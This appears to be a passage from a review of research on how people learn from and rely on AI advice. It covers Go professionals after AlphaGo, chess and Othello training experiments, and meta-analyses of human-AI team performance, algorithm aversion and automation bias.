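Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and professionals later began training with similar programs. The professionals still play tournament games without AI help, so the records of those games show how well they play on their own.

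Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million early moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a stronger-than-human program, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it rated best. If those chances were 48% and 50%, the player's decision scored 98 out of 100. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–17.

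Professionals also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not seen in their records of earlier games. The quality of these novel moves rose by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for all other moves. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only 0.1 points worse.

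Shin and colleagues argue that memorising the AI's best moves can't fully explain the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence of moves. These tests do not rule out that players memorised smaller patterns, since Go players learn standard patterns for one corner and reuse them when the full board position is new.

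Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined the timing more closely, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Play barely improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when people could see only the moves it had made. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the release of Leela Zero let players see an AI's estimates of the chances of winning and the continuations it expected. Nearly all of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves.

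The researchers conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning as well as its moves. That is plausible, but the release also gave professionals a strong opponent to practise against whenever they liked.

They also compared players who had access to these programs with players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who mostly did not. The players in the military showed no similar improvement. However, they also had little time to study and could enter at most one tournament a month, so the groups differed in much more than access to AI. The players in the military also played so few games that the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

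### A change in style that began before AlphaGo

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied how far the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. KataGo predicts who will own each part of the board, and the researchers then add a stone at random and see which predictions change together. The strength of the link between parts *i* and *j* is

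$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

*d* is the distance between the two parts, and *L*₀ sets how quickly links weaken with distance. Each Δ is the change in predicted ownership, and the bar denotes an average over many random stones. *E* adjusts for the size of a contested area and the number of empty points next to a group. The researchers summarise the network by its largest eigenvalue, which they call tension. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights.

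They measured tension in about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. Tension stayed fairly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–19 and then settled above its pre-2008 level.

AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began eight years before its victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that Crazy Stone, an early program with a new search method, appeared around 2006. But programs then were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. More likely, something else started the rise and AI later strengthened it.

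The researchers attribute the shift to learning from AI, partly because tension falls as amateurs become stronger, so general improvement should have lowered it. However, tension may not keep falling as experts improve further. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since random moves produce more of it than professionals' moves do.

### What game records can attribute to AI

Comparisons over time also reflect other changes, such as who was playing and how they trained. But a sharp rise after 66 years of level performance is much better evidence for an effect of AI than a gradual trend would be. AI probably improved professional Go, though we can't tell from the records by how much.

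Records of individual players have another problem, because people choose whether to use AI. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can have an engine review a finished game. People who used these reviews improved more than those who did not, but they were also more motivated and more skilled to begin with. After adjusting for this, Riedl and Bogert found that the reviews had no average effect on learning. The average person reviewed only 1.2 of their first 50 games, so the finding may not apply to a professional who studies with an engine every day.

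Better play also does not show that the professionals became better at judging AI advice. Copying the AI would earn a perfect decision-quality score, as it would on the puzzles that tested the grandmasters, and the professionals received no bad suggestions to reject.

### Twelve weeks with a help button

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI help in chess clubs. The trial had 216 participants, according to Glessmer (2026), who writes about teaching. All the participants had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

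Participants played chess against an engine adjusted to their level, in addition to their usual coaching. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, players in both conditions got an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert didn't reveal the move. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

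After 12 weeks, players with alerts alone had improved by 64%, and players who also had the button had improved by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. These percentages are gains, so if both groups had started at 100, they would have finished at 164 and 130, with the button group about 21% lower.

The button group had played significantly better during training, so a coach who looked only at the training games would have chosen the worse method. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference in unaided play was still there in tests some weeks later.

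The button group played 24% fewer training games, which probably explains part of the loss. If gains were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have reduced the 64% improvement to about 49%. The rest of the gap would then come from learning less in each game. The researchers found that requests did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Players chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the difference between the two groups.

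Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew it was bad for their learning. Glessmer reports that 40% of them would choose to have no tips in future training. The button harmed learning less for players who had already spent more hours a week on chess, but it harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones.

The trial is good evidence that help on demand can slow learning, but not that people lost skill, since both groups improved. Both also learned more than club members who had not taken part, although that comparison was not randomised and keener players may have been more likely to join. No group trained on the platform without AI, so we can't tell how much the alerts themselves helped. They may have worked because they left the player to find the move, as in the one-off experiment with chess alerts.

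### Asking for the move and asking why

A single session with an AI seems to make much less difference. In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, people with the chat assistant finished the first puzzle with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for another 100 people without it. Both groups then played the two related puzzles alone, and those who had used the assistant averaged only 0.25 more discs per game (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +1.1). They still rated their success in these games higher than the other group did (2.95 compared with 2.51 out of 7).

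Among people who had the assistant, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Thinking aloud went with better unaided play and asking for the move with worse, but neither pattern held while they had help:

| Share of messages | Correlation with discs while assisted | Correlation with discs when alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

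One participant opened with "where?!" and then sent "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This person narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 playing alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. That participant lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs, averaged 36 alone and described the assistant as unhelpful.

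The type of question also affected the reply. People who asked whether their last move had been a mistake were more likely to get a description of the board, while people who asked what to play usually got a move. Messages that suggested a square and asked whether it was good counted as thinking aloud, but they often got the answer too. Li and colleagues confirmed part of this by rewriting real messages and keeping everything else the same. Rewriting a message to ask for the next move made a direct answer more likely.

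That experiment shows that wording changes the reply, but it doesn't show that the reply changes what people learn. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later averaged 1.8 more discs than people who had never had the assistant, but they may have been people who study a board closely anyway. The researchers adjusted for how skilled people were before the help began, but their measures of skill barely predicted unaided scores even in the group without AI.

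### How much the AI reveals

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the answer people could get from an AI. Its 132 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, and then alone again for eight minutes. On request, the AI revealed the position of one object for some people and three for others, and it was always right. Using it took a fifth of a point off the score for a solved puzzle.

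Revealing three positions seemed to help while the AI was available and made no detectable difference afterwards. Revealing one position did not help at the time, and people in that group scored lower afterwards than those who had never had an AI. That difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.08), so it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier.

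The score is also an imperfect measure of skill. It counts correctly placed objects per minute, and a random order puts one object in the right place on average. Someone who submitted a random order every ten seconds would score about six per minute, far above the median of 3.35 in the final phase. Only fully solved puzzles earned points, which gave participants a reason not to guess, but a difference in score may still partly reflect speed.

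The average for the more informative AI may hide opposite effects on stronger and weaker participants:

| Correct objects per minute, final phase | No AI | AI revealed three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher initial score | 4.82 | 5.19 |
| Lower initial score | 3.36 | 2.63 |

The weaker participants asked for help on more puzzles than the stronger ones (37% compared with 22%) and spent less time working alone first. This fits the idea that they let the AI do work they would have learned from. However, Wu and colleagues tested the gap between stronger and weaker participants within each group, not whether it was larger with AI, so the evidence that AI widened the gap is only suggestive.

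They also found that people who had used the AI on more than 40% of puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for non-users with similar initial scores. These users also took longer, averaging 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. But people who were tired or losing interest might both ask for more help and do worse later. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it showed no average harm from the more informative AI.

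The chess trial gave people far more opportunity to become dependent. It lasted 12 weeks, and players could press the button as often as they liked. Wu and colleagues' participants could ask only once per puzzle and usually had to pay. Either difference could explain why only the chess players showed a clear average loss. Researchers could test this by charging chess players a small amount for each press.

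### Losing the means to check advice

People who rely on AI might lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes, just as a chess player who never learns to calculate will not see that promoting the pawn on c7 to a queen allows stalemate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) traces this worry to Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls this problem a central dilemma for human oversight.

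The argument holds only if using AI leaves people less skilled than they would otherwise be, and less skilled people are worse at catching the AI's errors. The chess trial supports the first condition for people who are still learning.

The evidence that experts lose established skills is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors' skill had declined.

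Most of the evidence for the second step comes from comparing different people. Very experienced radiologists resisted more of an AI's wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked code written by an AI agent, and those who rated their own Python skills higher oversaw the agent more effectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so familiarity with the tools did not seem to replace knowledge of the subject. Neither study followed the same people as their skill changed.

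The inference is strongest when the AI misses something. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also find fewer of the ones the AI misses, because both tasks require the same skill. The inference is weaker when the AI makes a wrong suggestion, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. People who could not solve a large maze quickly could still see that the AI's path went through a wall.

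The nearest direct measurement comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), although its participants judged news rather than an AI's recommendations. They did so first with an AI's help and later without it. Once the help was gone, they became worse at recognising fake items, while their recognition of real items stayed stable. This pattern indicates that they became worse at telling real news from fake, not just more willing to believe things.

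None of these studies measured whether becoming less skilled through AI use makes people accept more of its wrong advice, so that link remains an inference. The chess trial could have tested it with one more session, showing both groups the same new positions with good and bad suggested moves. If the button group accepted more of the bad moves, the cause could be weaker chess or a habit of trusting a button that had always been right. Telling players that the suggestions came from an unfamiliar club player would reduce that habit's influence and make the effect of skill easier to see.

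## What reviews and pooled analyses show

An experiment on AI advice usually tests one task with one system, so its result may depend heavily on the task. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to find what holds on average. This works best when the experiments measure the same thing, but studies of reliance often measure different things.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two alone

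Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. To compare scores from different tasks, they used an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

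If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five percentage points. The full formula includes a slight correction for small samples.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On that same test, they would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of the two.

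| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

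The result depended most on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which one research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

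Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But the same pattern could appear even if everyone judged advice equally well. Suppose that advice always adds five points because people mostly keep their own answers. People who score 80% alone and work with a 70% AI will then reach 85%, ahead of both, while people who score 60% alone and work with an 80% AI will reach 65%, far below the AI. The bird result is hard to explain this way, because gaining nine points from an AI weaker than yourself takes good judgement about which advice to accept.

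The averages are a poor guide to any particular system because 97.7% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. In the comparison with people alone, less precise results tended to show larger gains, which is some sign of publication bias. There was no such sign in the comparison with the better of the two.

### The same comparison with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The same team has since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, the meta-analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

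As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the results don't establish that the shortfall has grown. The shortfall was smaller when eight unusual experiments were left out (*g* = −0.20).

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show that AI helped people, but not whether people would have done better by copying it. The analysis also excludes preprints, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now outdated.

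The team itself checked only 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which papers to include, and it found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. However, models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

As AI improves, it will more often outperform the person working with it, and a person with the final say will have fewer errors to catch and more chances to introduce one. The average could therefore become more negative even if people judged advice as well as before. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch rare, very harmful errors, so a negative average doesn't mean that people should leave every such decision to the AI.

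Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI did different parts of the work. This fits the idea that people lose accuracy when they have to judge complete answers. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as ideas for new experiments.

### Experiments that told people the right answer

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no detectable difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that people had not had a fair chance to learn from them. They reviewed the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten gave people the correct answers.

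| Compared with the better of the two alone | Results | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

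This is weak evidence that feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe, though the idea is plausible. The most encouraging figure comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in one of their chatbot experiments, with mixed results.

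### Reviews of algorithm aversion and automation bias

Researchers studied reluctance to use algorithms long before the term "algorithm aversion" existed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018. In more recent reviews, researchers have tried to explain why people show aversion to algorithms in some experiments and appreciation in others.

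*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the decision did not need to be tailored to an individual (effect size 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (−0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting.

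Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study, so the ratings may not match what participants believed. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which is one more reason not to measure reliance by attitudes.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion among consumers (−0.21) and argue that aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The choice of tasks alone could produce an average aversion, and the average might have shown appreciation if researchers had mostly studied sales forecasts.

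Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found a modest average reduction (0.23). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best (0.55). They suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. Both could make people more willing to accept advice, but neither helps them tell good advice from bad. The first would work just as well for an algorithm that many people wrongly find useful.

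The evidence on remedies for automation bias is less systematic. Raees and Papangelis describe a 2026 review by Romeo and Conti, which links the bias to people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and the explanations they see. Raees and Papangelis also examined 22 studies of appropriate reliance themselves. Seven reported that an intervention helped, five that it did harm and six that it had no clear effect. The interventions that helped included making people think first and offering a second opinion, while showing the AI's uncertainty was among those with no clear effect.

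Counting results like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and "helped" can mean different things. The count includes Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, in which making people think first reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy.

### The same name for different measures

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying reliance. Ten studies used the traditional view, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two used the dominance view, which looks at whether the AI's influence did good or harm. The same decision can get very different labels:

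| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

Someone who corrects a mistake by taking good advice has relied appropriately in one study and over-relied in another.

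These differences can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose chess players judge whether positions are winning, with advice from a program that is wrong on 40 of them. Half of the players have taken a chess course, and the researcher wants to know whether the course reduced over-reliance.

| On the 40 positions where the program is wrong | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 20 | 30 |
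| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong from the start and unchanged | 20 | 10 |
| **Final answers that match the wrong advice** | **24 of 40 (60%)** | **19 of 40 (48%)** |
| **Right answers given up** | **4 of 20 (20%)** | **9 of 30 (30%)** |

The course reduced over-reliance from 60% to 48% by the traditional measure, but increased it from 20% to 30% by the measure that takes players' first answers into account. The players got better at chess but worse at resisting bad advice. A meta-analysis that pooled both figures as "over-reliance" would average a decrease with an increase.

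The list of formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator of the weight of advice, which would turn a weight of 0.3 into 3.3.

Vaccaro and colleagues avoided these problems by pooling performance instead of reliance. But performance alone can't show whether people improved by judging the advice better or just by accepting more of it.

### Effects that change with experience

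The effect of AI advice on a player may change considerably between the first game and the tenth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 had examined whether its effect changed with experience. They propose measuring four effects separately.

In an invented example, players reach their 50th game with different histories:

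| Advice in the first 49 games | Advice in game 50 | Good decisions in game 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 50% |
| None | Yes | 62% |
| Every game | Yes | 56% |
| Every game | No | 46% |

The immediate effect is the effect of advice on someone who has never had it before, here a gain of 12 points (62 − 50). The habituation effect is the difference that past experience of advice makes to someone who has advice now, here a loss of six points (56 − 62). Their sum is the global effect, the difference between always having advice and never having it, here a gain of six points (56 − 50). The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it, here a loss of four points (46 − 50), which would suggest that the players have become less skilled.

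A trial that compared only "always" with "never" would show the six-point gain but not that the benefit had halved. Players might have started to follow the program blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Recording how much right and wrong advice players accept would also help, since blind followers would accept more of both and players who ignore the program would accept less.

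A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would let researchers estimate all four effects. Some people always have advice, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it partway through, at different times. At each point, researchers can compare people with different histories who are making decisions at the same stage.

About a fifth of the trials they reviewed randomly assigned advice to individual decisions instead of to people. Everyone then gets a mixture, so nobody's experience resembles either always having advice or never having it. Suppose that people gradually come to agree with an AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplified model, a long trial of this kind underestimates the global effect by

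$$(1-p)(2a-1)\,b$$

where *p* is the share of decisions with advice, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *b* is how much more often experienced users agree with it than new users do. With advice on half of the decisions, an 80% accurate AI and a 20-point rise in agreement, the error is six percentage points. If people instead learn to agree 20 points more with right advice and 20 points less with wrong advice, the error is ten points. Such a trial would miss half of the benefit of learning to judge the AI.

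Judge–adviser experiments may have a related problem. By the tenth case, a participant giving an "unaided" first answer has already seen the AI's advice nine times and may have learned from it.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the proposed design needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than random assignment of each decision when the bias grew strongly, and about 3,700 when it grew weakly. The median trial in their review had 89 people. For a small trial, it might be better to give half of the participants advice throughout and the other half none, although this design can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. Their framework also assumes an algorithm that stays the same and gives one recommendation at a time, so it doesn't directly cover chatbots.

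### Findings from many experiments and findings from one

Three findings have the broadest support. People are usually reluctant to change their answers when given advice. On decision tasks, a person working with an AI tends to do worse than the better of the two would do alone. Whether people prefer advice from a human or a machine varies with the task.

Much less evidence supports any particular way of improving people's judgement. The gain from lessons about an AI's weak spots on the traffic light task and the evidence that a help button slows learning in chess each come from a single experiment. Too few experiments have trained people on labelled examples, and their tasks and measures differ too much, for an average to mean much yet.
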